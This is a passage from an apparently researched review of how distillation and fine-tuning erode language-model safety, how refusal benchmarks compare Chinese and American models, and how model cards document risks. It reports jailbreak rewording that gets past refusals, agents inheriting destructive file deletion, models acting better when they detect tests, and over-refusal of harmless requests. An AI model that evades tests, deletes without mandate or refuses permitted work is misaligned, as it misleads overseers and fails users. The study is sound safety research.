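They also trained one copy of Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. On a mathematics test, the LIMA version solved 14.7% of the problems and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. GPT-4o judged the same answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, and it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24% of the time. Human raters may also have overlooked errors, which could explain part of LIMA's success with them, although Zhou and colleagues checked 50 answers and found that 88% did what the prompt asked.

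Defenders of the hypothesis reply that its critics misread it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how long a program must be to get strong performance from a given model. A pretrained model can already perform that well, but only with a fairly long program, and further training makes the required program dramatically shorter. On this definition, alignment training can be superficial, in that it makes existing abilities easier to reach, and still take many examples. This seems a reasonable fix, but it makes the hypothesis much less useful to a developer who wants to know how much work they can skip.

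Safety appears to depend more on superficial changes than mathematics does. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports an attempt to isolate the part of alignment that only restyles a model's words, and to add that part alone to a base model. The base model then did well on tests of safety and toxic language, but not on mathematics or on questions that invite common misconceptions. One explanation is that refusing is a simple skill. Another is that the safety tests mostly check whether the model refuses, and a test that required it to understand a disguised request might give results closer to those in mathematics.

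### Do copies inherit refusals?

Gudibande and colleagues also tested their copies with sentence openings that tend to draw out toxic text. The copies were significantly less toxic than the base model, and their toxicity fell further as the researchers added ChatGPT data, because the copies learned to decline as ChatGPT did. The researchers had called imitation "a false promise" in their 2023 abstract, but they softened this verdict when they published the paper at a conference as *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024). In the new abstract, they accepted that imitation can teach a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic output.

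The toxicity result helps explain Vicuna's good safety score. Vicuna's training conversations were much like those in this experiment, so it probably picked up some of ChatGPT's caution, though Baichuan's questions may also have been too easy. OpenAI's work on harm reached developers outside the frontier this way, without their doing any such work themselves.

LIMA shows that a few example refusals can be enough for a model to handle most sensitive prompts safely. Its 1,000 training examples included 13 in which the assistant turned down some or all of a harmful request and explained why. LIMA answered 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit. This is roughly what one would expect if the model had learned how to write a refusal much better than when to give one.

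In 2023 researchers trained base models on a chat assistant's answers. These models had no safety training, so any refusal they picked up was a gain. By 2026 researchers were often distilling into models that already refused harmful requests, and training on the copied answers could undo their safety training.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that all three student models became easier to attack on most safety tests after learning from a teacher's answers to harmless instructions. On one test, successful attacks on a student from Google's Gemma family rose by about 35%. The loss of safety depended partly on whether the training data marked the user's and the assistant's turns in the same way as the finished chatbot. Leaving the markers out preserved more of the student's safety but made the student less useful.

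*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained student models on a teacher's answers to make the students harder to jailbreak in several languages, but they became less safe. The paper also cites parallel work in which students learned from the teacher's full set of word probabilities instead of its finished answers, and their safety fell even further. Outsiders can rarely see those probabilities in a closed model, so the second method is mainly relevant to companies that distill their own models.

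### Safety training wears off

Developers can weaken a model's refusals without copying another assistant. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can make a model less safe, though by less than fine-tuning on harmful data does. One likely reason is that almost every example in ordinary data shows the model complying with a request. A small company that trains a downloaded chat model on its customer-service records may make it less safe, and will probably not notice unless it tests for harm afterwards.

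Part of the explanation may be that current safety training mainly changes the opening words of an answer, as *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that chat models differ most from base models at the start of an answer. The model learns to open with a refusal, and the rest of the answer follows from that, but it learns much less about how to stop once it has begun to comply.

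Developers can apparently train safety more deeply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models on comparisons in stages and measured how strongly the training pushed down the words of unsafe answers. The effect was about three times as large as with standard DPO over a whole answer, and still 2.7 times as large between the 20th and the 100th token, so the gain wasn't limited to the opening. Shallow safety is therefore partly a result of how developers have chosen to train.

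No method yet makes safety training permanent in a model that anyone can download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them a lot of work. People have already published thousands of uncensored models.

Casper and colleagues see more promise in controlling what a model learns in the first place. Removing a whole field of science from the pretraining data, such as the biology relevant to weapons, seems to give a more lasting safeguard than removing toxic language. Someone who later fine-tunes the model can fairly easily make it willing to answer again, but has to teach it any knowledge it never learned. Baichuan's filtering of violence, pornography and hate speech was mostly the less durable kind.

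Some researchers now build this problem into their experiments. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes an attempt to distill safety from a small model, made safe during pretraining, into three ordinary models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The researchers then trained each safe model on school mathematics problems and counted successful attacks before and after. The count after the mathematics training is more relevant to open-weight models because it better reflects the condition in which many people will use them.

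### Distilled reasoning models

The claim that copying transfers style but not ability dates from 2023, and Gudibande and colleagues gave reasons why it might not last. They had used weak base models, a modest amount of data and the simplest method, and they expected better base models or much larger datasets to narrow the gap in ability. All of that has since happened. Developers also learned to copy chains of thought, which gives a student model the steps to imitate as well as the result.

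In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) studied how turning an ordinary assistant into a reasoning model affects its safety. They compared reasoning models with matching ordinary assistants. Developers had made the reasoning models by distilling a stronger reasoning model, fine-tuning on written chains of thought, or using reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used for R1.

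The reasoning models solved 70.8% of the problems in one mathematics test and 20% in a much harder one, compared with 49.8% and 6.7% for the ordinary assistants. With the change from ordinary assistants to reasoning models, the distilled models' safety score, which is the share of harmful requests that did not produce a harmful answer, fell from 80% to 20%.

Models fine-tuned on written reasoning had a different mix of problems, becoming both more harmful and more likely to refuse. Their toxicity score rose from 13% to 41% even when the instructions forbade toxic content. When prompts included examples of protecting personal data, the share of answers that leaked it rose from about 22% to 83%. They also refused 83% of harmless questions about right and wrong, up from under 1%. A count of refusals would therefore have been a very poor guide to their safety.

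Reinforcement learning did less damage on toxicity but the most on stereotyping. Kini and colleagues found that larger losses often went with a larger KL divergence from the original assistant, the measure RLHF uses as a penalty. This suggests that developers could use KL divergence as an easily computed warning sign, though it would not fix the losses.

Their summary chart shows a fall on all six qualities measured, but the safety figure comes from distilled models, the toxicity figure from fine-tuned ones and the stereotyping figure from models trained by reinforcement learning, so no single model necessarily got worse on all six. There is still fairly strong evidence that a developer who trains only for reasoning should expect to lose some safety, and needs to test for the loss and train again.

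### Unsafe habits that pass unseen

Reliable behaviour matters most for agents, because an agent that deletes the wrong files does more damage than a chatbot that writes something rude. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested whether a student model would pick up a teacher model's destructive behaviour from training data that showed no sign of it.

The student picked them up and was otherwise about as capable as before. When a task required deleting something, it did so in 46% to 97% of cases, and its scores on general tests stayed close to those of the model it started from. On school mathematics, for example, it scored 73.2%, compared with 70.4% for the starting model. A company that checked the data by eye and tested the student on standard benchmarks would have found nothing wrong.

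The researchers used only Llama and Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters, and they could not transfer a habit that the teacher showed only in response to a trigger, perhaps because they had instilled it too weakly. Still, their result suggests that a developer who distills a stronger model can copy its faults along with its abilities, even after cleaning the data. They recommend testing both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks.

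Neither this study nor the work on reasoning models shows a copy inheriting its teacher's good judgement in situations outside the training data. This doesn't rule out the possibility, since researchers have mostly looked for harm. But for now, a developer has no good reason to assume that a copy of a careful model will also be careful.

### Anthropic's accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and said the companies had used resellers.

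| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic said the company was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, programming, data analysis, control of computers, images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by agents, tool use |

Anthropic said it was highly confident about who was responsible, citing IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It also said MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic described its evidence but did not publish the underlying records.

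None of the three companies had replied in public when TechInformed reported the story. Lichtenberg (2026) set the accusation within a long argument about what separates fraud from standard practice. Anthropic itself called distillation a legitimate method that labs routinely use on their own models, but objected to competitors using it in breach of Anthropic's terms.

In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. In September it raised its total to almost 200 million exchanges in five campaigns and linked 151 million of them, made between May and July, to Alibaba, as Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*. By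 comparison, Gudibande and colleagues had used fewer than 100,000 conversations and answers.

By then governments had joined the dispute. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models after it released Kimi K3 in July, and that several researchers pointed out that nobody had produced evidence. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation of its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. When US agencies issued an advisory on 8 September, the ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

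The advisory named six Chinese firms, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. The number of exchanges does not show how many a company used in training, or how much its models improved.

### What the companies would have copied

If Anthropic's account is accurate, the companies wanted Claude's abilities and had little interest in its refusals. Almost everything on Anthropic's list is a skill that customers pay for. Millions of requests about programming and data analysis would produce few refusals, so a student model trained on the answers would have had little chance to learn to refuse.

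Anthropic predicted that models made this way are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. The experiments on distillation from harmless data support this prediction, but Anthropic reported no tests of the companies' models. It also had reasons to stress the danger, since it competes with these companies and used the same post to argue for restricting their access to chips. Some of the safeguards are separate programs that monitor the use of Claude, so they could not have passed to a copy.

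The prediction also leaves out any safety work the companies did after distillation. Moonshot had described automated red-teaming for Kimi K2, and DeepSeek had trained R1 with a separate safety model. If the companies did similar work on their newer models, those models' safety depends much more on that work than on what the companies took from Claude.

DeepSeek's smaller campaign is the most relevant to alignment. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, in effect using it as a reward model. Hugging Face had similarly used GPT-4's grades to train Zephyr. Depending on the criteria, DeepSeek's models may therefore have picked up some of Claude's standards as well as its skills.

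Anthropic also said DeepSeek had asked Claude for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarian rule, probably to train its own models to steer users away from such subjects. If so, DeepSeek used an American lab's assistant to help meet the Chinese state's rules on political speech.

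## Tests of what released models refuse

Meta admitted in 2023 that Llama 2-Chat sometimes refused harmless prompts containing alarming words, and outside researchers soon measured how often. For *XSTest* (2024), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and 200 similar prompts that were unsafe. The largest Llama 2-Chat refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright with Meta's original system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each conversation, and 14% without it.

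Llama 2-Chat's refusals of harmless prompts suggested that it was reacting to single words like "kill" rather than to the whole question. A test with only unsafe prompts would have missed this and made the model look excellent. Good tests now include both harmless and unsafe prompts. Tests that compare Chinese and Western models also have to deal with political requests, which one country may forbid and another may treat as ordinary.

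### How testers measure refusal

A tester collects prompts, decides which ones a model should refuse, runs them and grades the answers. Many graders are now language models, because people are slow and expensive, and testers check them against people on a sample. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, compared their AI graders with human coders on 480 answers. They reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.94. Kappa measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

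$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the graders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If both graders call half the answers refusals, they would agree on half by chance, so a kappa of 0.94 means they agree on 97%.

Even a reliable grader can give a misleading result if it only sorts responses into refusals and compliance. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time, so by a simple count its refusal rate would be zero. But the model repeated the claim at full strength in only 44.5% of cases. It toned the claim down in another 35.4%, and in the rest it seems to have written a post without the claim.

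The mix of prompts matters at least as much as the grading. Suppose a tester puts 300 requests to two imaginary models, A and B:

| Type of request | Number | A refuses | B refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political criticism | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Dangerous instructions | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Harmless questions | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 300 | 105 (35%) | 105 (35%) |

Both models refuse 35% of the requests, but A's refusals mostly protect a government, while B's mostly protect the public. If the tester had used 150 political requests and 50 dangerous ones, and the refusal rates had stayed the same, A would have refused 135 of the 300 requests (45%) and B only 75 (25%). A reader who took refusals as a sign of safety would conclude that A was much safer, even though it helps with four out of five dangerous requests.

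### Refusals in a Chinese classroom

*ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as assistants for teachers and students. Its safety questions included 250 requests that a model should refuse, 250 harmless questions that sound sensitive, and 100 prompts designed to trick the model into misbehaving.

| Model | Refused what it should | Answered harmless questions | Resisted tricks |
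|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-InnoSpark | 99.7% | 99.7% | 72.8% |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | 99.0% | 98.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97.0% | 100% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.7% | 100% | 43.0% |
| InnoSpark-235B | 75.4% | 100% | 56.2% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro (ByteDance) | 61.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.4% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.0% | 100% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.5% | 100% | 100% |

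Four of the six Chinese models refused at least 94.7% of the requests in the first column, and none of the American models refused much more than half. The two InnoSpark models are specialized for education, and one of them has extra safety training. Doubao is a clear exception among the Chinese general-purpose models, so a developer's nationality alone doesn't determine how often its model refuses.

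Jiang and colleagues had sorted the requests that a model should refuse into two kinds. One covers harms that most countries recognize, such as invasion of privacy, illegal activity and dangerous instructions. The other covers what they call region-specific content, including state governance, core values, ethnicity and religion. They then compared the gap between Chinese and American models on each kind:

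$$(C_{\text{region}} - U_{\text{region}}) - (C_{\text{universal}} - U_{\text{universal}}) = 28.9 \text{ points}$$

*C* and *U* are the average refusal rates of the Chinese and the American models. For example, a gap of 60 points on regional content and 31 on universal harms would give about this result. The 95% confidence interval runs from 18.8 to 38.5 points, so the Chinese refusal rate almost certainly exceeds the American one by more on regional content than on universal harms, at least for these models.

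A high score on regional content mainly shows that a model follows one country's rules, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. The pattern also fits China's two refusal tests, which require a model to refuse at least 95% of questions in one and at most 5% in the other. The strictest models in the table meet or nearly meet both limits, though they were tested on different questions.

The Chinese models still refused more on universal harms, which suggests that their caution is not purely political. But the American models may have redirected some of these requests instead of refusing them. On a separate set of harmful requests, where the right response was to steer the student towards something constructive, GPT-5.4 scored 100% and Claude 98%. A model that responds this way could fail a test that rewards refusals even if it gave out no dangerous information.

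The table shows little of the over-refusal that *XSTest* found in Llama 2-Chat. Jiang and colleagues did find that models with higher safety scores tended to score lower on practical teaching, with a correlation of −0.83, and they suspect that refusal training makes models less open. Outright refusals can't be the main reason, since every model answered nearly all the harmless questions. The correlation is also based on only nine models and 45 teaching tasks.

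### The same petition in Canada and China

Liu and colleagues began with a similar comparison between countries. They used 58 requests for help with authoritarian abuses, such as manipulating elections and suppressing the opposition, and 58 nonpolitical requests of similar severity. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger on the political requests.

That figure comes from four Chinese and four American models. About 17 of the 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four produce a difference at least as large, so chance could easily explain it. The difference disappeared when Liu and colleagues left out GPT-4o and Gemini. Any claim that Chinese models are especially strict about politics therefore depends heavily on which American models are in the comparison.

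Their main experiment avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself. They wrote requests on 18 topics, all about lawful and peaceful activity, in 12 versions each. The versions varied whether the user wanted to express an opinion or organize other people, whether this was for or against the government, and whether it took place in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Only the names of two cities and the word for the government differed between places.

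| | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals by four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Refusals by four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. For Chinese cities, it withheld the plan and pointed the user towards official channels. General caution can't explain this difference, because the model helped with the same task for the Canadian city. The invented places also rule out the possibility that the models are less helpful whenever a request names a place.

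The Chinese models also refused 59.7% of requests to organize others, compared with 32.6% of requests to express an opinion. Political scientists have similarly found that Chinese censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but suppress messages that could bring people together to act. Even when the user supported the government, the models refused 53.7% of requests to organize people in its favour, compared with 23.6% of requests to speak in its favour. On matched activities with no political content, organizing raised refusals by only 8 percentage points.

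The models were less selective than the censors, however, and refused 41.7% of requests for criticism that involved no organizing. They could distinguish criticism from mobilization. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the same requests, three of the four models correctly labeled political criticism as something other than mobilization 95.2% of the time. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify some of the requests.

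Liu and colleagues suggest that developers make their models refuse too much because a forbidden answer harms the developer more than a needless refusal. This is plausible, although China's cap on refusing permitted questions does discourage needless refusals somewhat. But the companies choose the questions used to check this themselves, and they have little reason to include criticism of the government.

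Liu and colleagues stress that their experiment can't show why a model refuses. The American models also refused nearly a quarter of the requests set in China and almost none of the others, although no Chinese regulator approves them for release. Those refusals might reflect concern for the user's safety, since organizing a petition can be riskier in Beijing than in Atlanta. The models might also have learned to refuse from censored Chinese text in their training data. Either explanation could apply to a Chinese model too, in addition to the law, and the refusals would look the same whatever the cause.

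### Propaganda and uncomfortable facts

*InfoOps Bench* tests political caution on content that most people would want a model to handle carefully. Each week its pipeline collects about a million articles and posts from state-linked sources, extracts claims that would do serious harm if people believed them, and samples 50. Each model receives every sampled claim in four framings, from a plain request for a post to a role as a news influencer. Quelle and colleagues count an answer as compliance if it repeats the claim as given or makes it worse.

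A model might do well on this test because it recognizes propaganda, or because it avoids politics altogether. To tell these apart, Quelle and colleagues added 50 bland political facts, such as Finland and Sweden joining NATO, and 50 well-grounded claims that the Chinese government dislikes, for instance that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests.

| Model | Complied on state-media claims | Complied on bland facts | Complied on claims critical of China |
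|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62% | 96% | 41% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 91% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| GLM 5.2 | 76% | 99% | 92% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 98% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash complied far more often with requests to spread harmful claims from state media than with requests to post claims critical of China, such as a true sentence about Tiananmen. Its compliance was 29 points lower for the state-media claims than for bland facts, and 78 points lower for the critical claims. The drop on the critical claims was 64 points for Kimi K3, 55 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and between 14 and 18 for OpenAI's current models. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the critical claims than with the bland facts.

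Quelle and colleagues conclude that political censorship accounts for part of the apparent caution of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models. Their controls show that these models filter criticism of China, but it is less clear that this filter had much effect in the main test. The claims in that test came from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state sources, which seldom attack Beijing. DeepSeek's models showed little caution there, complying with about two thirds of the claims. Moonshot's Kimi K3 resisted most of the claims while complying with 88% of bland facts, and some of that resistance looks like real caution about propaganda. Comparing the state-media claims that mention China with those that don't would largely settle how much the filter mattered.

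GLM 5.2 hardly filtered criticism of China. This is odd, because its predecessor GLM-5.1 refused 99% of what it should have under *ELBench*, including the regional content. The two versions may behave differently, but the tests also differed. Quelle and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English and reached the models through an intermediary, OpenRouter, while *ELBench* is aimed at Chinese schools. Zhipu could also keep its political filter in its own chat service, outside the model, in which case foreign users of its weights would never encounter it.

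The results on bland facts also show that over-refusal persists. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored best on propaganda but complied with only 70% of requests about bland facts. It often added unrequested advice about journalism ethics, which the grader counted as toning the claim down. The same family of models answered every harmless question in *ELBench*, so Claude seems much more likely to over-refuse requests for political posts than questions from students.

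### Deflections, canned messages and omissions

Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment with the Chinese models in Chinese. The difference between opinion and organizing was almost the same, at 29.2 points compared with 27.1 in English. But the difference between requests about China and requests about a foreign democracy, about 62 points in English, was 42.4 points smaller in Chinese.

When asked in Chinese, the models often declined political requests without openly refusing, so this result doesn't show that they are more open at home. In 23% of their answers to these requests, they neither refused nor helped. They recommended official channels, for example, or hedged so heavily that the user got little of use. In English they did this in only 2% of answers. When Liu and colleagues counted these deflections as failures to help, the gap between models from China and those from elsewhere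 grew again, though it remained smaller than in English.

Some refusals come from a developer's filter rather than the model. In Quelle and colleagues' test of 200 prompts with claims critical of China, Moonshot's filter blocked 55 and returned an error. Kimi K3 complied with about 48, so the filter accounts for a little over a third of the roughly 152 prompts that didn't get compliance. Most of the political caution therefore came from the model itself and might well remain when someone else runs the weights.

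Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, used the form of a refusal as a clue to its origin. They asked 14 models from China, Russia and the West, including two configurations of Google's Gemini, to describe 2,371 political figures, using prompts in up to six languages. An error message or an identical canned reply to many questions suggests a separate filter, while a refusal with its own wording more likely comes from the model's training.

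Only 3.3% of the roughly 156,000 answers were refusals, because most politicians aren't controversial. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more often about people born in China than about anyone else. When asked about Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, DeepSeek replied that it could not answer and was there to be "helpful and harmless". That wording comes from alignment research, but the refusal looks like censorship.

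Wenxiaoyan, Baidu's chatbot, rarely refused, even about Chinese figures, but it was among the models that most often left out something the others mentioned. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model failed to mention, for example, an alleged crime that at least 80% of the models had brought up. This method is less reliable than counting refusals. Most of the models were Western, so a Chinese model that disagreed with them would seem censored. Wenxiaoyan's answers were also shorter than average, and enough models agreed on an accusation or praise related to crimes for only 9 of the 57 Chinese figures.

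Mistral's model refused second most often among the Western models, which is surprising for a company that leaves moderation to its customers. Many of the refusals in this study were admissions that the model didn't know the person, and one from Mistral's model cited its reliance on data up to 2023. The study counts these admissions together with answers that avoid the subject, even though admitting ignorance is good behavior.

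### When users reword the request

A model that refuses most plain requests may still comply when someone disguises them. In *ELBench*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused nearly all the plain requests but did worst of the nine models on the disguised ones. GPT-5.4 and Doubao resisted all the disguised requests, though they were among the five models that refused the fewest plain ones.

The tricks count for a tenth of *ELBench*'s safety score, on which DeepSeek-V4-Pro beats GPT-5.4 by 86.1 to 76.6. If the five safety tasks had equal weight, DeepSeek's lead would shrink from 9.5 points to 1.9. Someone choosing a model for a school might reasonably prefer either weighting, depending on how likely they think pupils are to try the tricks.

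Liu and colleagues also found that a model can refuse strictly and still be easy to get around. When they had a program reword the political requests that Chinese models had refused in English, it eventually got an answer to 74.5% of them. They call these results preliminary. Claude and Gemini resisted much better, but nearly half the tricks in *ELBench* worked on the same version of Gemini, so how robust a model seems depends a great deal on who attacks it and how.

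Most people who meet a refusal probably give up or go elsewhere, even if a persistent user could get round it. That may be enough for a government that wants to restrict political information. It is much less reassuring for requests about explosives, because the few people who persist are the ones developers most need to stop.

Models built for particular countries or languages, often called sovereign models, had the weakest results. Chae and colleagues asked nine models ten harmful questions, first plainly and then with each question disguised in 75 different ways.

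| Model | Harmful answers to ten plain questions | Harmful answers to 750 disguised ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B (Meta) | 0 | 15.6% |
| Llama3-70B (Meta) | 1 | 14.5% |
| Qwen2-7B (Alibaba) | 0 | 32.3% |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B (Thailand) | 1 | 34.0% |
| Exaone3-7.8B (South Korea) | 1 | 36.5% |
| Mistral-123B | 2 | 56.8% |
| Qwen2, large version (Alibaba) | 0 | 61.5% |
| Nordic-Llama3-8B (Sweden) | 5 | 70.8% |
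| Ministral-8B (Mistral) | 2 | 73.6% |

The Swedish and Thai models both started from Llama 3, yet they gave harmful answers far more often than Meta's own version. Chae and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning, which is known to weaken safety training. But the two models' developers had also continued Llama's pretraining. If they started from Meta's base model, their models never had Meta's safety training.

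The test had only ten questions, and two of them asked for essays defending colonialism and slavery, which a history teacher might set as an exercise, so one or two harmful answers may not mean much. The Swedish model gave five, which is harder to excuse because at least three were answers to the other eight questions, on subjects such as crime, abuse and self-harm. The larger Qwen2 refused every plain question but answered most of the disguised ones, so a short test with only plain questions would have missed the problem.

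These models are now old, but Mistral's newer small models were also very compliant. In *InfoOps Bench*, the three Ministral models complied with 88% to 91% of the requests to promote state-media claims, more than any other company's models. In over 60% of their answers they made the claim worse, typically by inventing details. In an earlier run, one of them added a line about "turning deadly pathogens into weapons" that was not in the original.

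The tested models were almost as willing to promote propaganda as to post bland facts, roughly as one would expect from a developer that sells its safeguards separately. Even deployers who write their own rules are unlikely to want their chatbot to make a false claim more alarming.

### Malware, weapons and loss of control

Chinese models refused often in the classroom but less often in programming. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tested 15 open-weight coding models in 2025: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter. CAICT rated the risk of one model as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

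AI Safety in China reported detailed results that are worse than "medium" suggests. People without expert knowledge got working attack code in 32.7% of their attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used more advanced tricks, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

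ChinAI points out that CAICT mostly left out the models' names, so customers can't use the results to choose a safer model, and no company has to answer for a bad score. Still, CAICT is a state-affiliated institute, and it published unflattering findings about three of China's leading developers on a danger unrelated to political speech. It has announced another round of tests for June and July 2026. Companies register to take part and can earn certificates, so those that expect to do badly can presumably choose not to sign up.

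CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, also found that 6% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. A grader who reads only the final answers would miss this. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model from 2025, which it did not name, produced three times as much harmful content when testers tried to elicit it.

CAICT observed that Chinese tests mainly check whether models comply with domestic laws and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks and malicious intent. Concordia AI, the consultancy behind *AI Safety in China*, runs a monitoring platform that gives models a risk index covering four frontier risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control.

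Concordia's first report found that the highest risk index reached by any model had risen over the previous year in all four areas, by 17% for chemical risks and by as much as 50% for loss of control. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the indices of the GPT and Claude families stayed low, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax spiked early and then fell, at least on cyberattacks. A more capable model's answers can do more damage, so risk may rise even if models refuse just as often as before.

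In May 2026, AI Safety in China reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety with respect to loss of control was stagnating. Refusal training may explain part of this difference. Developers know how to train a model to refuse when someone asks for help making a weapon. But a model can deceive its users or evade oversight without being asked to, so it can be very good at refusing requests and still be no safer in this respect.

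By August the risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed what Concordia considers a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of its platform three weeks earlier, so a change in method might explain some of the rise.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use, which is a bigger problem for tests of loss of control than for tests of simple refusals. American labs have found comments in their models' written reasoning that a task was probably an evaluation. It isn't known how often this happens with Chinese models or whether it changes their scores. Outsiders can look for such comments in open reasoning models such as R1, though a model could recognize a test without mentioning it.

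This would affect some of the results above more than others. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the Canadian and Chinese petitions look equally artificial, so a model that detected the test should have detected it in both, and the difference in results would still need another explanation. A single rate, such as the share of malware requests a model refuses, comes with no such comparison, so detection could distort it. The problem is worst for invented scenarios in which an agent gets a chance to escape supervision, because a model that recognises the test has a strong incentive to pass.

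## Audits of model cards and public documentation

Tests show how a model behaves but give little information about what its developer did to make it behave that way. Outsiders depend mostly on public documents for that information, especially model cards. A model card is a short document published with a model that covers its training, intended use, test results and known limits.

Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), four years before ChatGPT. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) recounts that they suggested nine sections, including ones on training data, evaluation data and ethical considerations. They also wrote example cards for two models, one that detects smiles and one that detects toxic language.

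The researchers who proposed model cards were mainly concerned with fairness. They wanted developers to report results for different groups of people, so that a buyer could see, for instance, whether a smile detector worked worse on some faces than on others. They did not have chat assistants in mind, although the section on ethical considerations can cover risks and what the developer did about them. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) also raises the concern that cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects.

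### Hugging Face before ChatGPT

The best baseline comes from Hugging Face, which encourages developers to write cards for the models they upload. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, counted 74,970 model repositories there on 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT's launch. Only 32,111 of them, about 43%, had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

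What they found in the card was very uneven:

| Section | Filled in, all 32,111 cards | Filled in, 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

These figures are high estimates, because Liang and colleagues searched for keywords and a single sentence could count as a section. Only 8.1% of the sections on intended uses covered misuse or unsuitable uses. The share of cards with a section on training was rising, while the shares with sections on limitations and evaluation were falling. Developers had adopted model cards before ChatGPT, but most were already leaving out the parts about what could go wrong.

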